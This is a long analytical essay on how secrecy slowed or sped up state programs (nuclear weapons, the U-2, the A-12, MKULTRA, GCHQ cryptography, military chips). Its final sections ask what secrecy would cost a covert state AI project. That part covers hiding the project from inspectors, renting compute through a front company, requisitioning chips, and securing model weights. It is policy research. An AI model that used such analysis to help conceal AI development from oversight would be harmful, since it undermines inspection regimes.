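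Secrecy gives a state a reason to make the mistake of buying a complete kit from one discreet seller, which requires fewer conversations than placing dozens of orders with honest suppliers. But a buyer on the black market can't easily check the quality or complain, and relying on one seller exposes every customer if that seller is caught. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they traced a shipment from the factory to the ship that carried it.

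### Natanz and Fordow

Concealment affected how Iran built its two enrichment plants. Iran kept its centrifuge program largely secret until 2002, when an exile group revealed a site at Natanz. Iran had dug large halls there, covered them with concrete and earth, and planned to install about 50,000 centrifuges. After the exposure, it accepted inspections at the site.

Iran then secretly built another plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Western governments revealed it in 2009. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, or 6% of the number planned for Natanz. That was far too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to produce roughly one bomb's worth of uranium a year.

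A hidden plant can thus be much smaller than a declared one without having proportionally less military value. Iran could also get more out of the limited space by installing better centrifuges, and it later installed some at Fordow. Comparing the two plants doesn't show how much time the tunneling added, because Iran never built a similar plant on the surface.

Fordow's depth was mainly useful after its discovery. For years, many analysts doubted that Israel could destroy the plant alone. In June 2025, after Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear program, American bombers struck Natanz and Fordow with some of the heaviest conventional bombs ever made.

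### Separating the causes

The table compares eight programs. For those that produced a weapon, the years run from the start of serious work to the first test or device, or in Pakistan's case to a usable capability. For the rest, they run until the program stopped or was exposed.

| Country | Secrecy | Sanctions | Foreign help | Resources | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Classified | None | Little | Rich industrial state | 5 | Tested in 1960 |
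| China | Classified | Western embargo | Soviet, until 1960 | Poor, but top priority | About 9 | Tested in 1964 |
| South Africa | Covert | Growing from the mid-1970s | Early training and a reactor, some parts | Small budget, own uranium, good engineers | 5 | Six weapons |
| Pakistan | Hidden, but its patron tolerated it | At times | Stolen plans, European suppliers | Modest, with rival agencies | About 15 | Usable weapon by the late 1980s |
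| North Korea | Partly hidden, with China's protection | American, throughout | Some, including centrifuge designs | Poor | About 25 | Tested in 2006 |
| Iraq | Covert | From 1990 | German centrifuge experts | Oil money, thousands of staff | About 9 | Stopped in 1991 |
| Libya | Covert | From the 1980s | Khan's equipment and designs | Oil money, few experts | More than 30 | Gave up in 2003 |
| Iran | Covert | American, throughout | Khan's equipment and designs | Large educated population | About 17 | Exposed in 2002 |

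South Africa built its first nuclear device as quickly as France did, despite hiding the work, facing sanctions and spending little. The comparison overstates South Africa's achievement, because its device was simple and never tested, while France tested a plutonium bomb. South Africa also needed another eight years to produce a weapon that met its own standards for use on an aircraft. Still, secrecy and sanctions evidently do not have to add many years to a program if the goal is modest and the country already has uranium and skilled engineers.

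China was poor and cut off from Western technology, and it lost Soviet help partway through, but it still built a bomb in about nine years. Its program shows that an isolated state can succeed, at least if it is large, gives the bomb top priority, and does not have to hide the work.

The two sheltered programs in the table were the slowest to succeed. Switzer describes how the United States tolerated Pakistan's program because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviets in Afghanistan. The program was inefficient despite this protection, and an essay published by the Stanton Foundation blames rivalry inside the country's nuclear establishment for delaying its plutonium work by ten years and slowing its uranium work for a decade. North Korea took even longer under China's protection. A patron apparently helps mostly by letting a slow program finish, so the fact that the sheltered programs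 all succeeded is weak evidence that they worked faster than hidden ones.

Libya is the most useful comparison with South Africa. Both countries hid their programs and were under sanctions, so secrecy and sanctions can't by themselves explain why only South Africa built a bomb. Libya had oil money and bought much of its equipment, but it had few people who could make the equipment work. Montgomery also doubts how badly Libya's leaders wanted a bomb, since they may have meant the program partly as a bargaining chip. The comparison suggests that skill and organization mattered most, though motivation is a possible rival explanation.

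We cannot tell from the table how many years secrecy itself adds. The programs that hid most thoroughly also faced sanctions or had trouble finding suppliers, and South Africa's one clear slowdown has several possible causes. A better test would be a covert program in a technically skilled country with normal access to foreign trade. Taiwan and South Korea came closest, because both could buy civilian nuclear technology from the West, but the United States made them stop before either built a bomb.

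## American secret programs that moved fast

Several secret American programs moved fast during the Cold War. The best known is the U-2, a spy plane that the CIA and the aircraft maker Lockheed took from approval to first flight in a little over eight months. Its speed suggests that good management can sometimes outweigh the delays secrecy causes, though one quick program can't prove that secrecy doesn't slow work.

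### The U-2

In the early 1950s, the United States wanted to photograph Soviet military sites from a height that Soviet defenses could not reach. Kelly Johnson, a Lockheed designer, proposed what amounted to a glider with a jet engine. The Air Force turned it down in 1954 and chose two designs that were more conventional, partly because it trusted two engines more than one. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, said he was not interested in a plane without wheels or guns.

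A small group of government scientific advisers liked the design. On November 24, 1954, President Eisenhower approved it verbally, gave the project to the CIA and told the Air Force to help. Johnson had assembled his engineers by December 3, according to an internal CIA history (1992), although Lockheed had no contract yet. The CIA and Lockheed signed a preliminary contract on December 22 and a formal one in March. Between the two, Richard Bissell, who ran the project for the CIA, mailed a check to Johnson's home to keep the work going.

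Lockheed's U-2 team began with about 25 engineers and grew to about 80 people. Johnson promised a first flight by August 2, 1955. The U-2 left the ground by accident during a taxi test on August 1 and made its first planned flight on August 4. Lockheed delivered the planes on time. Unredacted's *The Secret History of the U-2* (2013) puts the final bill for 20 aircraft at just under $19 million, 16% less than the $22.5 million the CIA had expected to pay. Neither figure includes the cameras or the engines, which the Air Force supplied.

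Secrecy removed several ordinary sources of delay. Eisenhower let the CIA pay from a reserve fund, and the agency's director could legally spend money without vouchers, so nobody had to defend the project in open budget hearings. Lockheed did not have to win a public competition. The CIA specified how the plane had to perform and dropped the Air Force's more rigid technical specifications. Johnson agreed that this would save a lot of money. When a question came up, he could settle it with a few CIA officials.

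Other advantages had little to do with secrecy. Johnson's design was already several months old when Eisenhower approved it, and the engine was in production for other Air Force planes. Lockheed had an experienced experimental workshop, the Skunk Works, where Johnson kept his engineers within 50 feet of the assembly line. They could usually fix a design problem in hours by penciling changes on the drawings. Their workweek rose from 45 hours to 65. The CIA also accepted a fragile plane that needed very skilled pilots. Johnson had designed it to withstand the stresses on a transport aircraft, not a combat aircraft.

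Secrecy did cause some trouble, but the burdens were small for a project with the president's support. Johnson had to take engineers off other projects without telling their supervisors why. A separate contract for engines might have exposed the project, so the Air Force diverted engines it was already buying for other planes. Bissell gave his staff its own contract, supply and communications people instead of using the CIA's regular offices.

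Compared with an ordinary Air Force program, the U-2 probably gained more time from secrecy than it lost. An open program with the same money and the same exemptions from normal rules would probably have been at least as fast, but governments rarely exempt open programs from competition and budget reviews.

Lockheed did something similar two decades later with Have Blue, the first stealth demonstrator, a small plane built to test whether an aircraft's shape could hide it from radar. The company won the contract in April 1976 and flew the first of two prototypes in December 1977. It saved time by taking engines, landing gear and flight controls from existing aircraft, and its designers could draw on published research about how surfaces scatter radar waves. Both prototypes crashed during testing, which might have done more damage to the program if it had been public, but the Air Force went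 ahead with a full-size stealth plane, the F-117.

### How a rejected idea gets a trial

With both the U-2 and the reconnaissance satellite that followed it, a secretive organization took up an idea that a more open one had rejected. Joseph and Poznansky use these cases to support their model of secret innovation.

In the model, a researcher secretly runs a pilot study that her manager would have refused to authorize. The study can change his mind because it improves the idea and roughly shows its value. By the time he sees good results, he can no longer avoid his share of the political damage from the study, so he only has to decide whether the idea is worth deploying.

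Joseph and Poznansky show that a sensible manager may prefer not to know what his staff are hiding, even if he could check without effort or expense. Suppose he expects to gain 1.2 from the project, after allowing for the chance of failure and the cost of deployment, and the pilot would do him political damage of 1.5. If he finds out about the pilot, he must either stop it or take the full blame, so he stops it and gains nothing. If he stays ignorant, he bears perhaps a quarter of the damage and comes out about 0.8 ahead.

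The manager's ignorance also lets a researcher lie about her results. The arrangement works best with what Joseph and Poznansky call "unscrupulous patriots," researchers who don't mind a controversial pilot project but worry as much as the manager does about deploying something harmful.

The main example is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a method of mind control. In 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, put the chemist Sidney Gottlieb in charge, with $300,000 exempt from financial controls. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge. One of them, an Army employee named Frank Olson, died soon afterward, reportedly after jumping from a hotel window. Dulles criticized Gottlieb's judgment in a letter, but the CIA did not extend its investigation to the rest of the program, which fits the prediction that managers will avoid learning the details.

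MKULTRA also shows how secrecy can waste time. After nearly a decade, Gottlieb concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful. One senior CIA official opposed the program when he learned of it, and he might have had it shut down in 1957 if he had known about it then. If so, secrecy prolonged a useless and abusive program by about six years.

The second example is CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. The Air Force was working on such a satellite in the mid-1950s, but its secretary, Donald Quarles, forbade building even a mockup without his specific approval. No country had yet put a satellite in orbit, and Eisenhower was promoting the peaceful use of space and trying to cut defense spending. A colonel on the project, Frederic Oder, proposed that the Air Force publicly cancel the satellite while the CIA secretly restarted it. Eisenhower approved CORONA in early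 1958, and it returned its first photographs in August 1960, after many failed launches.

CORONA supports the claim that open organizations reject risky projects, but it fits the rest of the model poorly. Oder's team did not win approval with the results of a secret pilot. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 also changed American views of the technology, so the Air Force might have funded the project openly by 1958. Joseph and Poznansky accept that the period after Sputnik is effectively a separate case.

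The U-2 fits the model better, because the scientific advisers studied Johnson's design in secret before they took it to Eisenhower. Even so, the model explains why the project started but not why Lockheed finished it so quickly.

### The A-12 Avenger II

The Navy's A-12 Avenger II, a stealth bomber for aircraft carriers, was also secret, but it went badly. It was a special access program, meaning the Pentagon guarded it more strictly than ordinary classified work. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the development contract in January 1988, with a price ceiling of $4.8 billion and a first flight due in June 1990. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ended the program in January 1991, before the plane had flown. By then the government had paid $2.7 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Dispenses ‘Rough Equity’ in Ruling on State Secrets*.

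Secrecy kept out some of the people most likely to notice the A-12 contract's problems. Abba (2026) recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that his Pentagon office routinely reviewed the costs of large contracts but could not review this one because it was so highly classified. A colleague got access on March 26, 1990, and reported the same day that the contract was a disaster. Gary Christle, the head of the office, estimated that it would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion.

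Christle could detect the overrun without understanding stealth technology. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) explains that he compared the contractors' monthly cost reports with data from earlier aircraft at similar stages. A Navy analyst had noticed signs of an overrun in July 1989, so routine access to the reports might have let Christle's office warn of it up to eight months sooner.

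Access alone would not have been enough, since the Pentagon's head of acquisition, John Betti, trusted the Navy and the contractors over Christle, partly because Christle was new to the program's data. By keeping Christle away from the program, secrecy had also made his warning less credible. Cheney assured Congress in April that the program was on course. On May 31 the Navy ordered six more planes for $1.2 billion, and the next day the contractors admitted they could not meet the schedule or stay under the ceiling.

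Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) lists excessive secrecy as one of four causes of the A-12 program's failure, along with protective Navy officials, a timid bureaucracy and optimistic contractors. The program abandoned standard reporting procedures, and staff passed information by word of mouth. According to the inspector general, Pentagon cost analysts had to leave their notes with General Dynamics for a security review after a visit in January 1990. One set was lost, and the company then decided that those notes had contained nothing classified.

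The Navy's own inquiry put more of the blame on people, concluding that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if officials had used them properly. The inspector general accepted this account. The program manager had seen the Navy analyst's warning but reported a lower estimate to his superiors. Abba's account deserves some caution, since his office had found the overrun and he later testified for the government. Secrecy probably delayed the warning by several months, but it gave managers more of an opportunity to hide bad news than a reason to do so.

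Most of the engineering problems had other causes. Neither company had enough experience with the composite materials the plane needed. They allowed nine months to get from design to assembly, when 14 was normal. They were also competing with each other for an Air Force fighter contract, which one Pentagon analyst thought made them reluctant to share technology.

General Dynamics blamed secrecy for the delay, arguing that it fell behind only because the government did not share what it already knew about stealth (Chesney, 2011, *State Secrets and Today's Supreme Court Decision*). If that was true, the contractors spent time and money solving problems that another secret program had already solved. The courts never settled the question, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that neither side could pursue its claims without risking the exposure of state secrets.

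### Guards, safes and clearances

The Joint Security Commission's *Redefining Security* (1994), a report to the secretary of defense and the director of the CIA, has the most direct figures on security spending. Its chapter *Understanding Security Costs* gives the following ranges.

| Type of program | Direct security costs as a share of operating costs |
|---|---|
| Unclassified | 0.5–1% |
| Classified, existence acknowledged | 1–3% |
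| Existence not acknowledged | 3–10% |

If an open program spends 1% on security and an unacknowledged one spends 10%, the secret program has about 9% less money for its actual work, a noticeable loss but one that most well-funded projects could bear. One manager of a special access program thought security could take up to 40% of operating costs. The commission considered this consistent with a widespread belief that such programs were extremely expensive to protect, but one manager's estimate is weak evidence.

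Most of the measured cost is pay for guards, security managers and the people who keep track of documents. The figures leave out the time everyone else loses. The commission describes one contractor whose staff regularly had to visit a sensitive site near Boston and had to stop and change planes on the way to hide the connection. Another contractor wanted to move 170 employees to a contract with the Defense Intelligence Agency. All of them already had clearances on record, but the agency insisted on reviewing each one again. It had processed only 32 after six months, and at that rate reviewing all 170 would have taken more than two and a half years.

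The commission suspected that these hidden costs were much larger than the visible ones but could not measure them. Harrison's more recent estimate, for three American departments in 2010, also leaves out the hidden costs and does not show what special access programs spend.

### When secrecy was cheap

Secrecy did little to slow work on the U-2, partly because the team was small and its members could talk to each other, as the scientists at Los Alamos could. The designer heard about problems on the assembly line within minutes. Two rival companies shared the work on the A-12 and planned to assemble the planes in a third city. That program would have been harder to manage than the U-2 even without secrecy.

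Suppliers with proven products helped just as much. Lockheed used a proven engine in the U-2 and borrowed major parts for Have Blue, so it did not have to explain its plans to many new suppliers or wait for them to learn difficult techniques. The A-12, however, depended on materials that its builders had not mastered. Secrecy probably reduces productivity more in that situation, because the people who could help may not be allowed to know about the problem.

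A protected budget let CORONA survive repeated failures, but it also let MKULTRA continue for years without results. The A-12's managers, by contrast, had to keep winning approval from the Pentagon and Congress, which gave them a reason to make the program look healthy. Protected money therefore works best when the sponsor can tell whether the project is succeeding. That was fairly easy with the U-2, because the sponsor could check whether it reached its planned altitude.

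The fast programs also didn't have to hide from inspectors at home. Lockheed designed the U-2 at its plant in Burbank, California, and the Air Force could quietly divert engines from its regular orders. If a treaty had banned the plane and let foreign inspectors audit those orders, the missing engines could have revealed the project.

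## Computing and cryptography: from military to commercial leadership

Secret government work once led both computing and cryptography. British engineers built Colossus, a codebreaking computer, during the Second World War, and in the early 1970s British government mathematicians discovered public-key encryption years before anyone published it. Universities and companies later made most of the progress in both fields. This change was due partly to secrecy but more to the growth of commercial markets.

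### Three inventions at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Armed forces had to deliver keys to every unit with a radio, which was expensive and getting more so. In 1969 the British military asked James Ellis, a cryptographer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, to look for a solution.

Ellis found a clue in a wartime report from Bell Telephone. It proposed that the recipient of a call add noise to the line while the other person spoke, then subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, and the callers would not need a shared key. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, writes that the American government had classified the idea, so Ellis may have had a clue that academics lacked.

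Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, recalls working out in bed one night that written messages could also be encrypted without a shared key. His January 1970 report proved that this was possible in principle, but the proof used impossibly large tables of numbers. For more than three years, nobody at GCHQ could find a practical method.

In the autumn of 1973 Clifford Cocks, who had recently left a doctorate in number theory, heard about the problem from his mentor at the agency and solved it that evening. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, has the receiver choose two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and send only their product, *N*, to the sender. The sender turns the message into a number *M*, smaller than *N*, and sends back

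*C* = *M*ᴺ mod *N*,

which is the remainder after dividing *M*ᴺ by *N*. The receiver uses *P* and *Q* to find a number *d* such that *Nd* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*P* − 1)(*Q* − 1). The message is then *C*ᵈ mod *N*. (Cocks did this last step in two smaller calculations, which give the same answer.)

If the primes are 5 and 7, *N* is 35 and the message 3 becomes 12. The receiver finds that *d* is 11 and recovers the message, because 12¹¹ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 35. An eavesdropper who sees 35 and 12 has to split 35 into its primes to find *d*. That is easy for 35 but extremely hard for a number hundreds of digits long.

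Cocks described his method to Malcolm Williamson, an old school friend who had also joined GCHQ. Williamson tried to prove it wrong, failed, and came up with another approach. In the simplest form of Williamson's approach, two people openly agree on a number *x* and a large modulus *q*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends *x*ᵃ mod *q*, and the other picks *b* and sends *x*ᵇ mod *q*. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power, and both arrive at *x*ᵃᵇ mod *q*, which they can use as a key.

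Outside GCHQ, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested the general idea in 1976 and published the same method as Williamson's that November. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the RSA method, nearly identical to Cocks's, in April 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its work until December 1997. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepts that GCHQ invented the idea in parallel.

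Secrecy did not stop GCHQ from discovering public-key cryptography. Ellis was about six years ahead of Diffie and Hellman, and Cocks was more than three years ahead of RSA. But GCHQ needed 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to a working method, while academics took about a year to get from Diffie and Hellman's suggestion to RSA. This is only one problem, and the academics may have had a clearer statement of it. But Cocks solved it quickly, so much of GCHQ's delay probably came from how few number theorists had heard of the problem.

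### What each side did with them

GCHQ shared Cocks's method with allied agencies but decided not to use it. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says the agency was right at the time, because the method would have needed special hardware and would still have been very slow, when the whole point was to save money. Slow computers therefore explain the early inaction better than secrecy does.

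Secrecy mattered more once people outside GCHQ had also thought of public-key cryptography. Singh (1999), in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, reports that Williamson wanted GCHQ to go public in 1976 and block Diffie and Hellman's patent application, but his managers refused, a decision they were starting to regret by the early 1980s. RSA Data Security, which sold RSA products, sold for $200 million in 1996. According to Schneier, the first military device to use public-key cryptography did not appear until the 1980s.

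The academics quickly took the idea further. They invented digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message, a use that Schneier says never occurred to GCHQ. They also proposed a family of codes based on a different mathematical problem. GCHQ had not anticipated these either, though Ellis notes that they were weak. The ideas in Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper now underlie most internet security protocols in regular use, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

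Schneier attributes the difference to the kind of user each side had in mind. Soldiers mostly communicate within a chain of command, whereas businesses often need to deal securely with strangers. He goes too far when he says the British never saw their invention as a solution to key distribution, since the military had asked Ellis to solve that very problem. But his explanation fits digital signatures well. GCHQ had few kinds of customers, and secrecy kept away people who might have thought of other uses.

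If GCHQ had published Cocks's method in 1973, the world would have had it a little over three years earlier. The practical benefit might have been smaller than that suggests, because mass demand for encryption came only with the internet. But GCHQ's secrecy could have done far more damage if no academic had rediscovered the method. The wartime patent secrecy orders also reduced follow-on invention for a few years, until other inventors caught up.

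GCHQ lost less than this history might suggest, because it could use whatever the academics published. When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982 and asked about the invention, Ellis would say only that "you people did much more with it than we did." But someone at GCHQ had to notice the publications, and Cocks learned about RSA by chance, from a copy of *Scientific American* he was reading at lunch. He later pushed for closer links with universities and set up an institute in Bristol where academics spend half their time on GCHQ's problems.

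### The first customer for microchips

The American government was also the first big customer for integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on a single chip. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) credits two decisions with moving the chips into mass production. NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962, and the Air Force soon did the same for the Minuteman II missile. The figures in the table come from *History of Computer Communications*.

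| Year | Total chip shipments | Shipments to the federal government | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

The government bought nearly 30 times as much in 1968 as in 1962, but sales to everyone else grew from nothing to $197 million. The government figures include NASA's purchases, so the military share was lower. By about 1980 the military accounted for only 7% of the market.

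Secrecy had little to do with this decline, since NASA had announced its choice of chips publicly. The government's orders helped chipmakers grow large enough to sell to businesses and consumers, and those customers soon outnumbered government buyers.

Companies that sell to a large market have a great advantage in a field with high fixed costs. If a chip costs $100 million to design, the design adds $10,000 to the price of each chip in a run of 10,000, but only $10 in a run of 10 million. Making more chips also helps manufacturers find the causes of defects. They can invest part of their profits in the next generation of chips, which they then sell to an even larger market.

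### The Pentagon tries to catch up

The VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990) says that by the late 1970s military products were using new chip technology ten or more years after it reached the commercial market, and that the delay was growing. Chipmakers were concentrating on memory chips and microprocessors for the mass market. Few other customers needed the chips the Pentagon wanted, which had to process radar and sonar signals very quickly and survive radiation.

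In 1980 the Defense Department started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) program, which spent about $918 million over ten years. It was the American government's largest semiconductor research effort of the decade, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The program paid companies such as IBM, Texas Instruments and Honeywell to make chips with features 1.25 microns (thousandths of a millimeter) wide, and later 0.5 microns.

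The early results were disappointing. GAO (1985), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, found that contractors had made only about half of the 29 planned types of chip by December 1984. Several contractors were expected to demonstrate working prototypes about 18 months late. According to initial estimates, fewer than 2% of the chips were usable, at about $5,000 each. The program's expected cost had risen from $339 million to $781 million, although most of the increase came from a decision to subsidize manufacturing and the use of the chips in weapons.

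The program did better later, when some production lines reached yields above 70%. The final report says that both generations of chips reached the manufacturing prototype stage before equivalent commercial ones. Leonard Weisberg, who had designed the program at the Pentagon, estimated that it gave weapons designers advanced chips three to five years sooner than they would otherwise have had them. He was not neutral, since by then he was a vice president at Honeywell, one of the main contractors. The leading chipmakers were also already working toward similar goals, and the auditors pointed out that nobody knew what the market would have done without the subsidies.

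Even when VHSIC produced a chip quickly, the military was slow to put it into a weapon. The first 1.25-micron chip worked in February 1983, but one of the earliest weapons upgrades to use the technology, a new radar processor for the F-16 fighter, was not due to enter production until 1991. Commercial chips went through several generations in those eight years. Much of the military's lag therefore came from how it developed and bought weapons.

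Secrecy was a smaller problem for VHSIC, partly because the program's managers resisted it. In 1984 the Pentagon's policy officials proposed classifying the whole program. The Pentagon's research officials objected that this would sharply raise costs and cause serious problems for managers and contractors. After industry also protested, the Pentagon settled for strict controls on unclassified information, but these were followed in few contracts.

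VHDL, a language for describing chip designs, was one of VHSIC's most successful products. The program released it from export controls in January 1984 and later helped make it an industry standard. Commercial designers adopted the standard even faster than the Pentagon did, and software companies built tools for it that the military could buy. This would have been harder if the policy officials had succeeded in classifying the program.

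### A smaller share of the world's research

Chips were part of a much broader shift. In *The Global Research and Development Landscape*, Sargent and Gallo (2021) calculate that American defense research made up 36% of global research and development spending in 1960 and 3.1% in 2019, the latest year in their figures.

The American government's total research spending more than doubled after inflation over this period, but spending by American businesses grew to more than 15 times its 1960 level, and other countries' research grew quickly too. American spending on research and development reached $937 billion in 2023, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026) says that industry now pays for about three quarters of the total and the federal government for less than a fifth.

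Given these shares, a defense ministry can no longer expect to be ahead in most technologies, as it might have in 1960. The shares are not evidence that secret research became less productive, because a secret laboratory as productive as it was in 1960 would still account for a much smaller share of the world's research today.

### Commercial leadership in AI

AI development is concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of the leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip).

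| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million |

The estimates are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. All five developers are American companies or parts of one. Together they used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that roughly 16 million were running worldwide, so the five developers used somewhat more than a third of the total.

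Ownership of the chips is even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies.

Researchers are harder to count than chips. Most people who have built the largest models presumably work for the companies that build them, since few other organizations have enough computing power. Industry's share of research spending is consistent with this, but the figure is not specific to AI.

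The commercial advantages that helped chipmakers also help AI companies. OpenAI has about a billion users, so it can spread the cost of a model across them. Its engineers can also use complaints and failed requests to find problems that internal testing missed. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026. That is more than 50 times what VHSIC spent in ten years, without adjusting for inflation, and more than a quarter of what the federal government spent on all research in 2023.

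AI companies, however, also keep many of their methods secret, so their commercial success is better evidence for the value of customers and money than for the value of publishing.

### Whether a secret state project would have to lag

Despite this history, a secret state project in AI does not necessarily fall behind, because a state can use what companies have already built. Such a project has no paying customers, no feedback from the public and only a small share of the world's researchers, so it would almost certainly lag behind unrestrained companies if it had to build everything itself.

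Published research is the easiest outside work for a secret project to use, because the project can read it without sharing its own. As long as its staff keep up with the field, the project can stay close behind, but copying alone cannot put it ahead or reveal the methods that companies keep secret.

A state can also buy commercial products. Sargent and Gallo describe growing recognition that the Pentagon must rely on technology that companies develop for commercial markets. The military's old chips show that permission to buy a product doesn't guarantee its quick adoption, but most of the reasons for that delay would not apply to an AI project in an ordinary data center, which does not need chips that survive radiation or fit inside a fighter. The project could use the same hardware as everyone else and could even rent computing power through a front company, since leading developers rent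 theirs.

Having no customers can even be an advantage. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's computing power went to serving its users. A secret project with no users could use nearly all of its own for research, so it could match OpenAI's research effort with about half as many chips. The project would lack user feedback, and nobody knows how much that would slow it down. Feedback probably matters more for making a product reliable and pleasant to use than for finding better ways to train a model.

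The most powerful option is requisition, in which the state orders a company to hand over chips, models or staff. Groves did something similar when the Army drafted IBM's best mechanic. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about 25% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. Diverting 2% of Google's holdings would give a secret project about as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

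Taking over a whole company would be much harder to hide, because its customers, investors and foreign staff would notice. A small diversion would be easier to disguise, though some employees would still have to know about it. The option is far more valuable to the US government than to most others, because the five companies that own most of the chips are all American. It could gain access to most of the world's AI computing power by giving orders to a handful of executives. Most other governments would have to buy, rent or smuggle chips.

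## What secrecy would cost an AI project

A covert AI project needs researchers, ideas, chips and electricity, and secrecy would restrict some of these much more than others. Nobody appears to have measured how much secrecy slows AI research. The evidence is mostly testimony and a few reports about AI companies that have become more secretive.

The largest body of testimony comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report for the company Gladstone AI. Harris and Harris spent a year asking more than 100 AI researchers, intelligence officers and data center builders how the American government could run a secure national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all tasks. Most of the interviewees are unnamed, and many had worked in security and had a reason to stress the threats. Harris and Harris are more credible when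 they admit that security would slow research, since this weakens their own case. The project they discuss would be classified rather than covert, so the testimony is less useful on the effects of hiding from inspectors.

### Compartments inside AI companies

AI companies published most of their important methods until a few years ago. By 2024 the leading ones had stopped, but thousands of their employees could still see the most valuable secrets, according to *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

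OpenAI has since tightened its rules. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company had adopted "tenting," a system that gives information about a project only to the people formally assigned to it. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* cites several people close to the company who said it had also begun vetting staff more thoroughly. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. No figure for the delay seems to be public.

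OpenAI developed o1 in a "tent", which limited information about the project to approved staff. In January 2025, o1 was the most advanced model OpenAI offered to users, but this success doesn't show that the tent was harmless. A company probably gives its most secret projects its best people and plenty of chips, which could make up for productivity lost to secrecy.

Aschenbrenner discusses security measures that slow a company's research by 10%. He argues that a country would be better off accepting that slowdown and keeping its lead than moving faster and having everything stolen. He assumed the 10% figure rather than measuring it. He also thinks that only a few dozen people at a company need to know exactly how a given breakthrough works, so the company could restrict those details and still tell other staff the basic idea.

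A need-to-know rule depends on someone knowing in advance who needs which details, and the officers at Oak Ridge got that badly wrong. Researchers told Harris and Harris that some individual insights could let a rival train a leading AI model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. If so, a team in the same project that never heard the insight would need ten times as much computing power to get the same result. The scientists cut off by the boycott after 1914 were likewise hurt most by missing the very best papers.

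A covert project could avoid much of this by letting its researchers talk freely with each other and restricting their contact with outsiders, as Los Alamos did. The researchers would lose little time, but any one of them could then give away nearly everything.

### Protecting the model

The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes five security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5, defined by the research institute RAND. SL1 should stop amateur hackers. SL4 should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable spy agencies, and SL5 should stop even their top-priority ones.

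One security expert who often works with AI companies told Harris and Harris that reaching SL4 would take at least 1.5 to 2 years and a huge investment. He and several others thought SL5 would almost certainly require new data centers. Several teams studying whether existing buildings could be converted had tentatively concluded that they could not. Researchers could keep working while the protection was put in place, if the project's leaders accepted the risk of theft, so they would not lose two years of progress.

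How much SL5 would slow daily research depends on how many people it covers. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study, told AI Frontiers that it would apply only to small groups working directly on the most advanced models, because most work in an AI company does not require direct access to those models' weights. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants to put all research staff in secure rooms and require more than one person's approval to run any code.

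Waiting for approvals could slow research considerably. If a researcher starts ten small experiments a day and waits 15 minutes for permission each time, the waiting adds up to two and a half hours, or almost a third of an eight-hour day. The researcher can do other things while waiting, but many experiments depend on the result of the previous one. Automatic approval for small experiments would remove most of the delay. Harris and Harris recommend investing in tools that make secure work more convenient, and think usable prototypes could be ready within a year.

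A covert project attracts fewer attacks than a famous one because rivals don't know where to look. But a single successful break-in could reveal that the project exists, so its leaders would have good reason to protect it at least as strictly as a declared one.

### Recruits who can keep quiet

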